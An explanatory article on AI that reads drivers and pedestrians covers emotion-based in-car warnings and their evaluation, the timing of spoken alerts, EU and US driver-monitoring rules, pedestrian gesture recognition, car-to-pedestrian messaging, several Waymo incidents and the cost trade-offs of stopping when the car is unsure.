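Suppose a driver is weary (risk 0.8), on the phone (0.8) and changing lanes (0.6) in a traffic jam (0.6), and the system is certain of all four. The overall risk is 0.72, above the high-risk threshold of 0.6. If the system mistakes weariness for happiness, which has a risk of 0, the overall risk falls to 0.44 and the warning becomes milder. If it mistakes weariness for anger (0.9), the overall risk hardly changes, but the model may advise the driver to calm down when they need to stop and rest.

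Inoshita tested five language models on 213 video clips, 13 of them high-risk. Misreading the emotion disrupted the messages most. GPT-5 mini kept the same tone and risk level in 48% of its messages when the system misread the emotion and in 88% when it misread the traffic. This is partly by design, since emotion has the largest weight.

The generated warnings had no clear advantage over a few fixed messages. On a combined score for tone, relevance, brevity, mental load and acceptability, the fixed messages got 0.795 out of 1 and the best language model got 0.790. For relevance alone, the fixed messages scored 0.669, lower than the most relevant model (0.730) but higher than three others.

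The combined score is doubtful. As a check, Inoshita scored sentences unrelated to the situation, and they averaged 0.677, higher than GPT-5 mini's 0.653. Short sentences score well on brevity and mental load even when they are useless. Language models also judged relevance and much of the acceptability, and no driver heard the messages, so the study can't show whether any of the messages would prevent a crash.

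### When the car should keep quiet

A car at 100 km/h travels 83 metres during a three-second remark. Jonsson and colleagues cite evidence that drivers who talk to in-car systems react more slowly and take risks, although they also slow down and leave more room. Inoshita cites a 2025 experiment on voice assistants that suggests a natural conversational style isn't necessarily safe.

Passengers distract drivers less than callers do. In a simulator study that Bond and colleagues describe, drivers made fewer errors when talking to a passenger than when using a hands-free phone. Passengers could see the road, and they paused or changed the subject when driving became difficult. An assistant that can't see the road is more like a caller.

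Talking can help when the driver has too little to do. Bond and colleagues cite an experiment in which a spoken task late in a long, tiring drive improved lane keeping. Useful information can also justify an interruption. Harris and Nass tested a voice that warned drivers aged 55 to 73 about hazards ahead and found a clear benefit, though with only 18 participants.

An assistant should speak at once about a danger the driver may have missed, if there is still time to react. It can chat on an empty motorway if the driver wants company. At a busy junction it should not offer sympathy, even if it has correctly judged that the driver is annoyed. Wording also matters, because Jonsson and colleagues report that comments on bad driving helped only when they blamed the road conditions rather than the driver.

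### What the law requires cars to notice

Vehicle rules focus on attention, which is easier to define than mood. Every new car in the EU has needed a system that warns drowsy drivers since July 2024, and one that warns distracted drivers since July 2026. The second system tracks the driver's gaze and warns them when they look down for too long, for example at a phone in their lap. The limit is six seconds at 20 to 50 km/h and 3.5 seconds at higher speeds, in which time the car travels more than 48 metres.

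EU law also requires the systems to keep only the data they need, delete it immediately after processing, and not make it available to third parties. The AI Act treats fatigue as a physical state, so detecting it doesn't count as emotion recognition.

The United States has moved more slowly. A 2021 law ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, to write a rule on technology that detects impaired drivers. NHTSA missed the first deadline, in November 2024.

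Even a rule about where drivers look needs some common sense. Inoshita cites research suggesting that attention warnings may treat a justified glance as dangerous. For example, a driver may need to look over their shoulder before changing lanes.

### Who goes first

Pedestrians and drivers usually settle who goes first without a gesture. A pedestrian stops at the kerb and looks towards an approaching car. The driver slows down, and the pedestrian takes this as an offer to let them cross. If the pedestrian steps forward, the driver sees that they have accepted and stops. If the pedestrian steps back or turns to a friend, the driver carries on. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026), a review of 620 publications, notes that the car's movement is still pedestrians' main source of information.

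Pedestrians can misread a car's movement, because a car may slow down for a pothole and not for the person waiting. A human driver can clear this up with eye contact or a wave, but a driverless car can't, and it may also fail to recognize the pedestrian's wave.

Pedestrians rarely gesture to drivers. *Gesture Matters* (Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat, 2026) cites research in which almost 90% of pedestrians turned their head or eyes before crossing, but fewer than 2% made an explicit gesture. Gestures matter most in a deadlock, when the rules don't settle who goes first and each side waits for the other. In a study from Qatar that the paper also cites, drivers gave way 2.8 times as often when pedestrians gestured.

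People may gesture more often to driverless cars. Mahdi and colleagues mention a virtual-reality experiment in which pedestrians gestured in 70% of encounters. But people in an experiment about communicating with cars have an obvious reason to gesture, so the share on real streets could be much lower.

### Recognising a raised hand

Mahdi and colleagues trained software to recognise four classes of gesture: stop, go, thanks or greeting, and none. They used 180 outdoor video clips, reduced each person to 17 points on the body, and measured their position and speed. The software classified 87% of the test clips correctly, but only 71% of the "stop" gestures. The percentages imply a test set of about 54 clips, with 12 of 17 "stop" gestures recognised.

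A raised hand can mean "stop" or "thank you", and the only difference may be how the hand moves. Mistaking "stop" for "thank you" is the more serious error because the car may drive on towards the person, whereas the reverse mistake wastes a few seconds.

The clips were also easier to interpret than a real street. Each showed one person from the front, and the researchers had trimmed the gesture clips to the moments that contained the gesture. A car's software has to find those moments among many people who aren't gesturing. If 2 pedestrians in 100 gesture, and the software wrongly detects a gesture in 5% of the other 98, it would report about five false gestures for every two real ones, even if it detected both real ones.

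### Letting the car answer

A pedestrian who signals to a car also needs to know whether the car has understood. Clérigo, Schrapel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions Between Pedestrians and AVs*, built a system in which the pedestrian wears a headset that displays messages from the car. The pedestrian can make a request by speech or gesture, the car decides whether the request is safe, and the headset shows the answer.

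In a survey of 124 people, mostly young and Portuguese, 68% ranked "Car, stop" as the best of five spoken commands. The favourite gesture was a raised palm, which 86% chose to accompany that command. People liked detailed instructions such as "Car, go around that" much less, and some objected to having to direct traffic. Waving the car forward was ambiguous, because the wave could also be meant for another pedestrian.

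The prototype took 366 milliseconds to recognise a spoken request with a small model on a portable computer, and got 7.0% of words wrong. With a larger model on a nearby server, it took 440 milliseconds and got 2.9% wrong. At 30 km/h, a car travels 3.0 metres in the shorter time and 3.7 metres in the longer one. Both times exceed the 300 milliseconds that a European standard allows for collision warnings, so Clérigo and colleagues treat speech as a way to make requests and leave emergency braking to the car's own sensors.

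The researchers demonstrated the whole system outdoors with a real vehicle, but they tested speech recognition on synthetic voices and didn't study people crossing a road. Few pedestrians are likely to put on a headset to do that. Everyone could see lights or displays on the car without one, but Tran and colleagues found that researchers still disagree about whether cars need them. Such displays tend to do better in virtual reality tests, while results with physical prototypes have been more mixed.

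### What has gone wrong on real streets

Several incidents involving Waymo's driverless taxis in US cities show that a social failure can be hard to distinguish from a failure of perception or rules.

In Atlanta in September 2025, a Waymo car drove around a school bus that was letting children off, although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. Waymo said the car couldn't see the lights or the arm from its angle, which would make this a failure of perception. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year and late November, at least five after Waymo updated its software. The company recalled the software in December, and the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation in January 2026.

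The Austin cases look mainly like failures to follow a rule, since the law requires drivers to stop for the bus and stay stopped. Social common sense could still have served as a backup, because even a person who couldn't see the lights would expect children to appear around a stopped school bus.

In Los Angeles, around the start of December 2025, a Waymo car with passengers drove through a police stop, close to a suspect lying on the ground. This was more clearly a social failure, because the cars and people were in plain view but the software didn't treat the scene as one to avoid.

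When traffic lights are out, human drivers watch each other and edge forward. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars were designed to treat junctions with dark lights as four-way stops, but when their confidence was low they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that the company's confirmation process couldn't keep up, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

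In Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a primary school. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been driving cautiously enough, given the school, the time of day and the other children nearby. The social question is whether the car should already have been going more slowly because children run into the road at drop-off time, since better perception alone couldn't have revealed a child hidden behind a car.

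Some of these problems can be solved without reading people. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can send a company the boundaries of an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Like the "speak to a person" button, this requires no inference, but it works only after someone has sent the message.

Stricter rules can't solve everything. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts about a driverless car stuck behind a slow cyclist. The opposite lane was empty, but double yellow lines prohibited overtaking. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the rule. A car with that flexibility would also need to recognise that the rule has no exceptions when the vehicle ahead is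 a school bus.

### The price of a wrong guess

A driverless car that misjudges a pedestrian can kill someone. An in-car assistant that misjudges a driver's mood may only be annoying, unless it speaks at a bad moment. By comparison, a customer service assistant that wrongly thinks a customer is frustrated wastes a few minutes of a worker's time, and a company can usually correct a wrong refund.

The hand-off rule, which compares the cost of a needless action with the cost of a missed case, can also show how cautious a car should be. If a needless stop costs £1 in lost time and hitting a pedestrian costs £1 million (both figures are invented), stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a collision is higher than about one in a million. By comparison, the assistant in the service example needed to be at least 17% sure that a customer was frustrated before transferring them.

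Still, a car should not stop whenever it is unsure, because sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash and a stationary car can block an ambulance. If every car stopped at the slightest doubt, traffic would jam much as it did in San Francisco.

Slowing down early is often better, and it serves much the same purpose as asking a question in a service call. It delays the car by a second or two, but the car can still stop or continue, and the pedestrian has time to show what they want to do. The pedestrian may take it as an offer to let them cross, so a car that slows down for someone at the kerb has to be ready to stop.
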